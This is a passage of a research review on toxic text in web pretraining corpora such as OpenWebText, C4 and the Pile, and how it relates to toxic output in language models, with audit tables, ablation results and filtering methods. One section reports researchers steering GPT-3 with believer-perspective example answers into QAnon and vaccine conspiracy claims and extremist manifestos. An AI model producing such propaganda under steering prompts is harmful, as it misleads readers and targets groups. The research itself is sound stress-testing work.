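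In a newer audit, *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. Their written instructions told it to separate toxic pages, which promote or commit some harm, from "topical" pages, which only discuss it.

| Collection | Toxic | Of which hate and violence | Of which sexual | Topical |
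|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |

The toxic shares that Mendu and colleagues found are very close to the 4.3% and 2.1% for the Reddit-linked corpora only by coincidence. Their audit did not include a Reddit-linked corpus, and it counted pages that encourage self-harm, drug dealing or health misinformation, which can be politely worded. Hate and violence made up only a small part of the total. GPT-4o probably missed many hateful and violent pages, since it caught 61% of the toxic pages in that category on a test set labeled by experts.

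Estimates of toxicity in C4 depend heavily on the method. Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1% of its pages were toxic. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used a different classifier and put the figure at 5.8%. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed everything that scored above 0.5 on Perspective, which cut about 24% of C4 and 19% of the Pile.

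The standard version of C4 leaves out pages with words from a list of obscenities, but Longpre and colleagues used a version that kept them. This difference can't explain the whole gap. About 2.3% of their C4 scored above 0.95, a larger share than Gehman and colleagues found above 0.5 in OpenWebText with the same classifier. Updates to Perspective are also an unlikely cause, because a 2023 rescoring of Gehman and colleagues' prompts gave lower scores.

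The two teams may have handled long pages differently. Since Perspective apparently reads only the start of a long text, an auditor can either submit a page once or split it into pieces and keep the highest score. Splitting will flag many more pages. The percentages may also be shares of total text rather than of documents, and the toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the others.

A standard format would make such figures easier to compare. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) notes that toxic text remains in most datasets after the usual filtering, and proposes that each new dataset come with a safety report showing the distribution of safety scores and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. But scores for Reddit-linked pages and old books may not be comparable, even if they come from the same classifier. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett and Jones, 2024) points out that public-domain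 texts differ from web pages in form and content, which makes the usual toxicity filters impractical or unsuitable for them.

### The same method on several corpora

The most useful comparison comes from Elazar and colleagues, who applied the same tests to ten corpora, including OpenWebText. They ran every sentence through a classifier trained on text from Wikipedia and Twitter, and counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged even one sentence. They also searched for words from a list of possibly offensive terms. The table shows five of the corpora, including OSCAR, another collection drawn from Common Crawl. The last column combines the paper's two categories of offensive terms.

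| Corpus | Documents with a toxic sentence | Median length in tokens | Listed terms per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 16.5% | 634 | 477 |
| RedPajama | 10.3% | 514 | 291 |
| OSCAR | 9.6% | 423 | 514 |
| The Pile | 8.3% | 361 | 312 |
| C4 | 5.8% | 227 | 1 |

OpenWebText had the highest share of toxic documents of all ten corpora, nearly three times the share in C4. But its documents are long, and a long document has more sentences that could trigger the classifier. Long documents are also more likely to contain a term from the word search. In peS2o, a collection of academic papers, 17% of documents contained a listed term, compared with 13.8% in OpenWebText. Academic papers are probably not more abusive than web text, but the median paper in peS2o has more than 4,500 tokens.

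A rough correction for length is possible. Suppose that every token carries the same small risk λ of setting off the classifier. A document of L tokens then has a toxic sentence with probability 1 − e^(−λL), so

λ = −ln(1 − share) / L

The median lengths give 0.28 per 1,000 tokens for OpenWebText, 0.26 for C4 and 0.24 for OSCAR. The mean lengths (970, 421 and 1,103 tokens) give 0.19, 0.14 and 0.09. OpenWebText has the highest rate both times, but its lead over C4 shrinks to between 9% and 32%. Its rate is between 1.19 times and double OSCAR's. The estimate is crude because it treats all the documents in a corpus as equally long and equally risky.

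OpenWebText falls slightly below OSCAR on the count of offensive terms, which doesn't depend on how the text is divided into documents. C4's count is close to zero because its makers removed pages with words from a similar list. The classifier still flagged 5.8% of C4's documents, so much of what it detects must be something other than the listed words.

Two other studies compared the parts of the Pile with each other. *The Pile* reports the share of words that a profanity checker flagged in each of the 22 sources, and most had less profanity than the Common Crawl part. Longpre and colleagues found the highest concentrations of toxic text in the books and web pages, and the books were clearly the worst.

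These results suggest that selecting pages through Reddit links did not produce cleaner text than crawling the web and filtering it. OpenWebText pages are more likely to contain something toxic than pages from the other corpora, largely because they are longer. Per word, the difference from an ordinary crawl is small or uncertain. WebText may be worse, but the only evidence is a single figure of 4.3%, because WebText was never released and the later comparisons could not include it.

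OpenAI used karma as a sign of quality, but quality is a poor guide to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues scored documents with a classifier that measures how closely they resemble Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. In both C4 and the Pile, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones. Books help explain this because they are carefully edited but often contain swearing, sex and cruelty.

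## How toxic text appears in model output

The toxic pages in the training data matter partly because models produce similar text. Gehman and colleagues call it "toxic degeneration" when a language model produces toxic text from a harmless prompt or with no prompt at all.

They tested base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions or behave as an assistant. A base model extends whatever text it receives, much as autocomplete does. The models included OpenAI's GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The team also ran CTRL with its label for linked web pages and then with its label for Wikipedia, and counted these as two models. All of these models are now historical, but researchers still use the same prompts to test newer ones.

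### How the team built RealToxicityPrompts

The prompts are the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText. The team discarded sentences shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, then drew 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's score range. They later removed non-English text and prompts of more than 128 words. They kept the second half of each sentence as the human-written continuation and scored the two halves separately.

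This left 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about 12 tokens. When one half was toxic, the other was usually non-toxic, and the two halves' scores were slightly negatively correlated (r = −0.08).

By design, the set contains far more toxic text than the web does. Half of the sentences scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 2.1% of whole documents in OpenWebText. About 50,000 sentences were toxic as a whole, but fewer than 22,000 prompts were, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts must be openings of toxic sentences. Because the original writers often followed these openings with something abusive, a model's results on the non-toxic prompts probably overstate how often it would produce toxic text from a random harmless sentence.

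### Output without a prompt

The team first gave each model only the marker that opens a text (or a period, for GPT-1) and collected 10,000 outputs of up to 20 tokens. To estimate how toxic the worst of n outputs would be, they drew n outputs at random from this pool, noted the highest toxicity score, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results.

GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.65 over 100 outputs. All five models passed 0.5 within 100 outputs, and most passed 0.9 within 1,000. GPT-1 reached high scores soonest, while GPT-3 behaved much like GPT-2. CTRL in Wikipedia mode was clearly the least toxic.

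With 25 outputs, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.33. Since every output started from the same point, they all carried the same risk p, and we can calculate it directly:

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.33, which gives p ≈ 0.016

So about one unprompted output in 63 was toxic.

### Output with a prompt

Each model generated 25 continuations for every prompt. The table gives the two standard measures: the highest toxicity score for each prompt, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

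| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web links | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

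Toxic prompts made toxic output much more likely in every model, but non-toxic prompts also often led to it. Model size made little difference. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the small GPT-2 in the table, but their results are almost the same. A medium-sized GPT-2 also matched the small one on non-toxic prompts, although its toxicity probability without a prompt was higher (0.45 against 0.33).

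CTRL's Wikipedia mode lost most of its advantage once the model had a prompt to continue. This mode was the same CTRL model with a different label, so it had also been trained on OpenWebText and books, although Gehman and colleagues at one point describe it as trained only on Wikipedia. They found the result surprising, but a dozen words from an angry web page probably affected the output more than the label did.

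In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) generated one continuation per prompt with GPT-2 and found that 4.2% of the continuations were toxic. If every prompt carried a 4.2% risk, the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts would be 0.66. The 2020 figure of 0.48 is lower, which is expected if some prompts are much riskier than others. The comparison is rough because Perspective changed between the two studies. Surana and colleagues also call their prompts non-toxic when they report the result, but mention toxic prompts when they describe the dataset.

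### What sets the models off

For 1,225 prompts, or about 1.2% of the set, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or higher for toxicity. For 327 of those prompts, all of the detoxified versions of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues added did too.

Many of these 1,225 prompts were toxic themselves. The harmless ones often contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An insult can naturally follow either one. An opening quotation mark signals speech, and people quoted in news stories and fiction are often angry. "Full of" has a well-known vulgar ending. The team found these patterns by reading the prompts but did not count them, so it isn't clear how many of the prompts they explain.

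At least 10% of the 1,225 prompts came from unreliable news sites or from pages shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. That share may not be unusual for the corpus, since news sites of low or mixed reliability alone supplied 12% of the traceable documents in WebText.

For the hardest prompts, toxic text is often the model's most likely continuation. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) gave GPT-2 Large the 1,199 prompts in the set's "challenging" subset. They used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. Even with only three continuations per prompt, 64% of the prompts led to at least one toxic result. They left out the other prompts because toxicity on them was already low. That low toxicity is compatible with the high figures from 2020, because Gehman and colleagues sampled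 25 continuations at a temperature of 1, which gives unlikely words many more chances to appear.

Models also tend to repeat what is in the prompt. The more profanity a prompt contained, the more likely GPT-2 was to produce profanity (r = 0.17). The same was true of identity terms, and the correlation was stronger for "woman", "gay" and "black" (r = 0.13) than for "man", "straight" and "white" (r = 0.08). Gehman and colleagues suggest that this copying may help toxicity spread from prompt to output. The correlations are weak, though, and the word lists are crude, since "black" and "white" are also colors.

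In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) saw similar copying in newer models. In the outputs they read, prompts containing insults or sexual remarks tended to produce more of the same. They also estimated how much each word in a prompt had contributed to highly toxic output. Nouns made up the largest share of the influential words, and terms for minority groups appeared often. However, they examined only prompts that had led to output scoring 0.8 or higher, with no comparison group of harmless outputs, so the result does not show that nouns or group names are more likely than other words to trigger toxicity.

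### Extremist and conspiratorial text

RealToxicityPrompts tests for rude and abusive language. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examines whether GPT-3 could write extremist propaganda. McGuffie and Newhouse worked at a terrorism research center at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies.

GPT-3 gave neutral answers when researchers asked it about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal. When they asked whether the anonymous "Q" was really a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence for this. The researchers then put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions. This time, GPT-3 answered that Q was a government insider and generated the claim that vaccines are used to sterilize people.

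GPT-3 also continued threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum, wrote anti-Semitic comments in Russian, and produced manifestos in the style of mass shooters. In an earlier project, the same center needed 10 to 12 hours of extra training on real manifestos to get comparable text from GPT-2.

McGuffie and Newhouse did not run a toxicity classifier on the samples. Perspective would surely have given high scores to the slur-filled forum posts, but it would probably have given low scores to many of the QAnon answers, which are short, calm and free of insults. GPT-3 could therefore switch from accurate answers to conspiracy theories with little change in its toxicity score. The standard test also limits outputs to 20 tokens, which is too short for a political argument to develop.

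The researchers designed these prompts to bring out extremist text and took their examples from the first or second attempt. The samples show what GPT-3 could write, but not how often it produced extremist text for people who hadn't asked for it. Its neutral answers to plain questions suggest that it was less likely to produce such text without these prompts.

### Newer base models

Base models with newer designs still show the pattern from 2020. For *IF-GUIDE* (2025), Coalson, Bae and colleagues trained four small models, with 160 million to about a billion parameters, on a sample of OpenWebText. The models produced at least one toxic response among 25 continuations for 32% to 35% of non-toxic prompts and 80% to 85% of toxic ones. The rate for non-toxic prompts is lower than GPT-2's 48%, but the models may not be less toxic, because Coalson and colleagues scored the output with Detoxify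 instead of Perspective.

They also rescored one model's output with a classifier trained to detect implied hostility. By this measure, 35% of non-toxic prompts and 78% of toxic ones led to toxic output, close to the Detoxify figures.

Zhang and colleagues compared the base versions of two larger models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with the versions their developers had trained to follow instructions. The prompts came from DecodingTrust, a 2023 benchmark that took its toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The percentages are the paper's "toxicity probability".

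| Model | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20.3% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 2.6% | 62.8% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 4.7% | 79.3% |

Instruction training reduced the rate of toxic output on non-toxic prompts nearly eightfold for Llama and nearly fivefold for Mistral. On toxic prompts, the rate fell by only about a third for Llama and about a fifth for Mistral.

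These percentages are hard to compare with those from other studies. The paper defines toxicity probability as an average score, but the base models' averages of about 99% would then exceed their expected maximum toxicity of about 0.85, which is impossible. The figures are more likely the share of prompts or outputs that were toxic. The paper also doesn't give the number of continuations per prompt.

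### Assistant models

Most people now use assistant models, which can tone down an abusive text or decline to continue it. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, gave DecodingTrust's 1,200 toxic prompts to five small assistants and asked for continuations of about 150 words. They also tested "reasoning" versions of these models, trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. Perspective scored only the final answers. The table shows the share of responses that were toxic.

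| Model | Neutral instructions | Told to avoid toxicity | Reasoning versions, neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 1.0% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.0% | 1.0% | 33.3% to 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7.3% | 6.6% | 18.8% to 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21.3% | 10.2% | 16.8% to 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.3% | 21.5% | 7.7% to 40.3% |

The reasoning versions were usually more toxic than the ordinary assistants. The two exceptions, versions of Qwen2.5 7B and 14B trained on the answers of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, were less toxic. Kini and colleagues attribute the general increase to training that rewards good reasoning without protecting the earlier safety training.

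Results for the same assistant can differ widely between studies. Llama 3.1 8B gave toxic responses to 3.2% of the toxic prompts in Kini and colleagues' test, compared with 62.8% in the test by Zhang and colleagues, which apparently used the same prompts. The main reason may be how the researchers presented the prompts. Kini and colleagues addressed the model as a helpful assistant, which makes a refusal or a milder continuation more likely. If Zhang and colleagues gave it only the sentence fragment, it may have behaved more like a base model. They may also have sampled several outputs per prompt.

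Another stress test used prompts from ToxiGen, which contains machine-written statements that imply something hateful about a minority group. According to *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), between 34% and 40% of the responses from four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants were toxic.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that would provoke toxic output. The closest to ordinary use are the 2.6% and 4.7% that Zhang and colleagues found for assistants on non-toxic prompts, but even these come from a sentence-completion test rather than real conversations. When Kini and colleagues instructed the models to be toxic, as someone deliberately misusing them might, the rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 28% to 64%, while Llama's stayed below 4%.

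All these assistants are small, and most date from 2024 or earlier. Comparable figures for the leading commercial models are scarce. Kini and colleagues note that the developers' reports on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cover safety and bias but not toxicity. Srikantha and colleagues report clear differences in toxicity between three open models and a commercial one, Claude Haiku from 2024. But Haiku was also the judge, so the comparison is weak evidence about commercial models.

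## Whether the training text causes the toxic output

GPT-2 learned from pages that included abuse, and it could write abuse. Many people conclude that the model inherited its toxicity from its corpus, and some go on to blame Reddit. Written out, the inheritance argument has four premises:

1. The Reddit-linked corpus contains toxic text.
2. Language models reproduce the distribution of the text they learn from.
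3. Models trained without the toxic text produce less of it.
4. In a mixed training collection, the Reddit-linked part adds more toxicity to the output than its size would suggest.

These premises can support three claims. The first is that toxic training text causes toxic output, wherever the text comes from. The second is that Reddit-linked corpora contribute to toxic output. The third and strongest is that these corpora are harmful because their pages were selected through Reddit, so pages chosen another way would have produced a less toxic model.

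### How closely a model follows its data

The audits leave little doubt that the corpora contain toxic text. The amount is less certain, because Perspective may have mislabeled a large share of the documents it flagged.

Language models learn to predict their training text, so a perfect predictor left to write freely would produce toxic text about as often as its corpus does. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher models, reports that their unprompted output was moderately less toxic than their training data. GPT-2's unprompted output was also less toxic than its training data, WebText. About 1.6% of the outputs were toxic, compared with 4.3% of WebText documents, although a 20-token output is less likely to contain an insult than a whole page.

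The sampling method may also matter. Gehman and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. This can exclude unlikely insults.

The same model can be much more or less toxic depending on its prompt, which is a harder problem for the premise. When the Gopher researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, larger models produced more toxic continuations. They then turned the prompts into questions and put a description of a respectful, polite conversation partner in front of them. Although the training data had not changed, toxicity no longer rose with model size, and it fell slightly except on the most toxic prompts.

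A web address in the prompt can make a model's output less toxic. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) prompted models with only the address of English Wikipedia and scored 4,096 outputs with Detoxify. The address lowered the toxicity of an ordinary model, and lowered it further in a model that had seen page addresses during training. CTRL's Wikipedia label also reduced toxicity when it was the only prompt.

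The training corpus determines what a model can write, but the share of toxic pages in it does not fix the share of toxic outputs. The model learns what kind of text tends to follow a given context, and toxic text follows some contexts far more often than others.

### Changing the training text

The best evidence that toxic training text causes toxic output comes from models that differ only in their training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained one-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of clean and toxic text, and found that more toxic text made the base models more toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 became more toxic after further training on toxic documents and less toxic after further training on non-toxic ones. Coalson and colleagues got less toxic models by retraining on filtered OpenWebText.

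Some results probably exaggerate the effect, because researchers often use similar classifiers to choose the training text and to score the output. A model could then improve its score by avoiding harmless words that the classifier rates as toxic. The reduction that Coalson and colleagues found was smaller under a different classifier, but it did not disappear, so the general claim that toxic text causes toxic output is still well supported.

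Comparisons between finished models are much weaker evidence, because the models differ in many ways. *OPT* (2022) reports that OPT-175B, Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, gave more toxic continuations than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. Meta's developers suspected that the unmoderated social media text in OPT-175B's training data was the cause. That text consisted of Reddit conversations, not pages linked from Reddit, so even if they were right, this would not show that a Reddit-linked corpus causes toxic output.

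An overview by Longpre and colleagues puts forums, social media and other conversations at 50% of PaLM's training data, yet PaLM was less toxic than OPT. The amount of social media text therefore can't explain the difference by itself, though the text's quality or filtering might.

### Removing one source from the Pile

Longpre and colleagues ran the most direct test of a Reddit-linked corpus. They removed near-duplicates from the Pile, sorted its 22 sources into nine groups, and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole collection. They then pretrained nine more models, each without one of the groups. The Reddit-linked corpus, OpenWebText2, was its own group, so one model was trained on everything except that corpus.

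The team ran the standard RealToxicityPrompts test on each model. It also used sentence openings that mention gender, racial or religious groups ("identity prompts" in the table), generated 50 continuations for each, and calculated the average share that were toxic. A negative combined score means the model became less toxic.

| Group removed | Share of data | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxic share, identity prompts | Combined score |
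|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% ± 0.7 | 0 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | 46.2% | 87.8% | 4.3% ± 0.6 | −2.1% |
| Code and math | 19.1% | 46.5% | 87.6% | 4.7% ± 0.7 | +0.6% |
| Biomedical articles | 14.9% | 46.3% | 87.6% | 4.6% ± 0.7 | −0.2% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | 46.4% | 86.5% | 4.5% ± 0.7 | −1.2% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | 46.1% | 88.2% | 4.7% ± 0.8 | +0.8% |
| Books | 6.9% | 43.5% | 87.4% | 4.0% ± 0.8 | −6.2% |
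| OpenWebText2 | 6.9% | 42.1% | 88.0% | 4.3% ± 0.6 | −5.2% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | 49.4% | 89.0% | 4.8% ± 0.6 | +4.2% |
| "Social" | 1.2% | 47.2% | 85.4% | 4.7% ± 0.8 | +0.4% |

The combined score appears to be the average of the relative changes in the three measures. For OpenWebText2, these changes are −7.3%, −1.0% and −6.5%, which average −4.9%. Rounding in the published figures can explain the difference from the reported −5.2%.

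Removing OpenWebText2 produced the lowest toxicity on non-toxic prompts. It also changed the combined score more than twice as much as removing Common Crawl did, even though Common Crawl supplied nearly four times as much text. This supports the fourth premise, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Removing Common Crawl raises the shares of OpenWebText2 and books from 6.9% to 9.4% each, which could offset part of the benefit.

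The paper gives one training length for models of this size, 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens. If every model trained for that long, a model without OpenWebText2 read more of the other sources instead. The experiment would then measure how OpenWebText2 compares with the text that replaced it, not the effect of adding OpenWebText2. The same would apply to any other group that was removed.

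A rough calculation shows what the result implies. Suppose that toxic output rises in proportion to the toxic text in the training data, and that OpenWebText2 has r times as much toxic text per token as the rest of the Pile. Removing it multiplies toxicity by

1 / (0.931 + 0.069r)

A reduction of 5.2% gives r ≈ 1.8. This is plausible because so much of the Pile is computer code, court documents and scientific articles, which rarely contain insults. A corpus of ordinary web pages could easily contribute more than its share of the Pile's toxic text, whether or not Reddit users had chosen the pages.

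Removing OpenWebText2 also made the models worse at some tasks. When the team trained each model further to recognize toxic and hateful text, those without the corpus performed 1.5% worse on average. Removing it also lowered question-answering performance by 1.4%. The models seem to have learned from the corpus both to write abusive language and to recognize it.

### Problems with the figures

The starting figure of 45.4% appears as 44.4% in another table in the same paper. Only 45.4% is consistent with the combined scores, so it is probably the correct figure for this experiment. If 44.4% were correct, removing OpenWebText2 would have reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts by 2.3 percentage points instead of 3.3.

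The group sizes are also inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues give books and OpenWebText2 the same 6.9% share, but list 118 GB of books and 63 GB of OpenWebText2. By those sizes, books would be 14% of the Pile and OpenWebText2 just under 8%. Removing duplicates may have changed the proportions, but the paper does not explain the mismatch. If the listed sizes are right, OpenWebText2 contributed more toxicity per gigabyte than books did.

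The "Social" group consists of posts from Hacker News (a technology forum), film and video subtitles, chat logs, emails from the energy company Enron, and proceedings of the European Parliament. It contains no Reddit comments, so the small change after its removal is not evidence about the effect of Reddit conversations.

A bigger concern is that Longpre and colleagues apparently trained only one model for each condition. They describe their experiments as "single shot" and cite the cost of repeating them. Models trained on the same data can differ by chance, and a single run does not show by how much.

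Chance may explain part of the Wikipedia result. Toxicity on non-toxic prompts rose by 9% in relative terms, but replacing 2.1% of the data with average text would increase the amount of toxic training text by only about 2%, even if Wikipedia contained none. The other possible explanation is that Wikipedia reduces toxicity far more than its share of the data suggests.

The paper's results for C4 suggest the same conclusion. Its model trained on unfiltered C4 appears in two tables with slightly different results. The combined scores calculated from those results differ by about 4.5%, a difference nearly as large as the effect of removing OpenWebText2. Almost all of it comes from the identity prompts, where the toxic share is 3.9% in one table and 3.4% in the other.

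The figures for non-toxic prompts look steadier. The C4 model scored 41.8% both times, and the five models that were each trained without one source (Common Crawl, code, biomedical articles, academic papers or legal texts) scored between 46.1% and 46.5%. The model trained without OpenWebText2 scored 42.1%, well below that range. Removing OpenWebText2 probably does lower this score, but these prompts may exaggerate the effect.

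### Testing models on the same kind of text

The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts come from OpenWebText, and OpenWebText2 is a larger corpus built in almost the same way. Leaving OpenWebText2 out of the training data therefore removes the text that most resembles the test. A model might become less toxic on these prompts because it has trained on fewer such pages, even if its behavior on other prompts hardly changes.

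Some models may also have been trained on the test sentences. Many non-toxic prompts are the openings of toxic sentences, so a model that has memorized the original ending will produce toxic text. WebText and OpenWebText overlap, so GPT-2 was probably trained on the sources of roughly three in ten prompts. Coalson and colleagues trained on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, about an eighth of the corpus, and then used the same benchmark.

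Researchers could measure this effect by comparing prompts from pages in a model's training data with prompts from pages outside it. They could also use prompts from a different source. The identity prompts in the experiment by Longpre and colleagues do not come from OpenWebText, and the toxic share for those prompts fell only from 4.6% to 4.3%, well within the margins of error.

The overlap weakens the case that OpenWebText2 has an unusually large effect, but it can't explain all toxicity on the benchmark, since models trained without a Reddit-linked corpus also do badly on it. There is moderate evidence that Reddit-linked corpora contribute to toxic output when they are part of a mixed collection, but the size of the contribution is uncertain.

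GPT-2 was trained only on WebText, so it must have learned its abusive language there. That doesn't establish whether it would have learned less from a different set of web pages.

### Tracing output to particular pages

Another approach is to start with a toxic output and look for the training documents that led to it. The simplest method is to search the training data for matching text. *TRACEALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which OLMoTrace, a tool that does this, linked output about harassment on internet forums to exact passages in the training data. The paper interprets such matches as signs that models often repeat memorized forum stories. But a match does not prove that one passage caused the output, because the model might have produced the same words after training on many similar pages. The output in this example was also about harassment, which is different from harassing someone.

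Finding the source of a model's output is difficult even when researchers know it is in the training data. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) further trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, then asked questions whose answers came from those articles. The strongest existing search method placed the right article among its top ten results 37.3% of the time, and their new method raised this to 52.2%. Toxic text should be harder to trace because a common insult has no single source.

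Influence functions try to estimate causes directly. They approximate how a small change in the weight of one training example would affect a particular output. Coalson and colleagues write the influence of example x on a measure f of the model's behavior as

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the log-probability of a toxic continuation. ∇f(θ) gives the direction in which changing the parameters makes that continuation more likely. ∇L(x; θ) describes how training on example x changes the parameters, and H, the curvature matrix of the training loss, adjusts for how easily they move in each direction. A high score means that giving the example more weight should make toxic output more likely.

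To test these estimates, the team trained a 160-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, then deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained it from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but also raised perplexity by 21%.

This could mean that the scores identified the wrong documents, or that toxicity comes from many weak influences spread across the corpus. The first explanation is more likely, because filtering the same corpus with a toxicity classifier worked much better. The highest-scoring documents also often contained many common tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", that had little to do with toxicity.

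Coalson and colleagues then scored individual tokens and compared their influence on toxic and non-toxic continuations. They selected 2% of the training tokens and penalized the model for predicting them, which cut expected maximum toxicity to a fifth to a quarter of its former level in most models. This shows that the method found useful targets, but not that those tokens had caused most of the original toxicity, because the penalty actively teaches a model to avoid such language.

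Different tracing methods can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. So far, tracing has helped researchers find harmful text in OpenWebText, but it has not shown that Reddit users chose worse pages than another way of selecting them would have.

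### Toxic models without Reddit links

GPT-1, which was trained only on books, is the clearest evidence that a model can be toxic without training on Reddit-linked pages. It is about the same size as the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues tested (117 million parameters against 124 million), but its output was more toxic on non-toxic prompts (0.60 against 0.48). Only GPT-2 could have gained an advantage from training on the pages the prompts came from.

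Gehman and colleagues suggest that the toxic language in those books explains GPT-1's results. The experiment with the Pile supports this explanation, since removing books reduced toxic output about as much as removing OpenWebText2 did. Models can therefore produce toxic output without training on Reddit-linked text. But comparing web pages with fiction is a poor way to judge how the pages were selected.

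C4 is a better comparison because it consists of web pages but does not depend on Reddit votes. The model that Longpre and colleagues trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 41.8% on non-toxic prompts, lower than the 45.4% for the full Pile but almost the same as the 42.1% for the Pile without OpenWebText2. An ordinary web crawl can therefore produce a model with a similar level of toxicity, although C4 and the Pile differ in many other ways.

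The Gopher researchers also found that a model trained on C4 was less toxic than models trained on MassiveText, DeepMind's own mixture of web pages, books and other sources. They concluded that how a dataset is built probably matters more than model size. This finding supports the general link between training text and output, but it provides little evidence about Reddit.

To test Reddit's role properly, researchers would need two sets of web pages from the same period, one chosen by karma and the other taken at random from a crawl. They would have to clean both sets the same way, match them for document length and total size, train several models on each, and use prompts from neither set. No published experiment appears to have done this. The audit by Elazar and colleagues suggests that the difference might be small, since most of OpenWebText's excess toxicity over C4 disappears after a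 rough correction for document length. The claim that selection through Reddit is what makes the corpus harmful therefore has little support.

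## Filtering toxic text out of the training data

If toxic training text causes toxic output, developers can try to remove that text before training. Filters make models less toxic, but they also discard harmless text and let some harmful text through. A model trained on heavily filtered data may also answer questions slightly less well and be worse at recognizing abuse.

### What filters inspect

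A filter can screen a web page by the subreddit where people shared it, the words on it, a classifier's score for the whole document, or scores for individual tokens. The invented examples below show the mistakes to expect from each method.

| What the filter inspects | Text it wrongly keeps | Text it wrongly removes |
|---|---|---|
| Subreddit | A racist article that someone shared only in a general news forum | An election report that members of a banned subreddit linked to so they could complain about it |
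| Listed words | "People from that country are born thieves." | A sexual health guide for teenagers |
| Document score | A long, calm essay with one vicious paragraph near the end | A news story that quotes a politician's insults |
| Single tokens | A slur-free insult made of everyday words, such as "they breed like rats" | The word for a female dog in a breeder's manual |

Filtering by subreddit takes little computation because it doesn't require analyzing the text of each page. OpenAI used a subreddit filter for WebText, but it appears to have removed few of the pages linked from subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined. Most of the toxic pages probably came from other subreddits, so even a filter that removed every page linked from the banned and quarantined ones would miss them. No published experiment appears to have compared models trained with and without a subreddit filter.

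Filtering with a word list takes almost as little computation. Longpre and colleagues took their version of C4, the cleaned web crawl, and removed every page containing any word on the standard version's list of obscenities. This removed 21% of the data and reduced their combined measure of toxic output by 26%. A classifier reduced it by 24% while removing only 14% of the data. The list was also less efficient on the Pile, where it removed 29% of the data for a 28% reduction, while a classifier removed 19% for a 27% reduction. The harmless pages that a word list discards also come disproportionately from some groups of writers.

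A classifier can use context, but it gives the whole document one score. If the score is too high, the developer discards the whole document, including its nontoxic paragraphs. Token filters avoid this waste, but they require a score for every token in the corpus, and a single token often isn't toxic without its neighbors.

### Strict and mild thresholds

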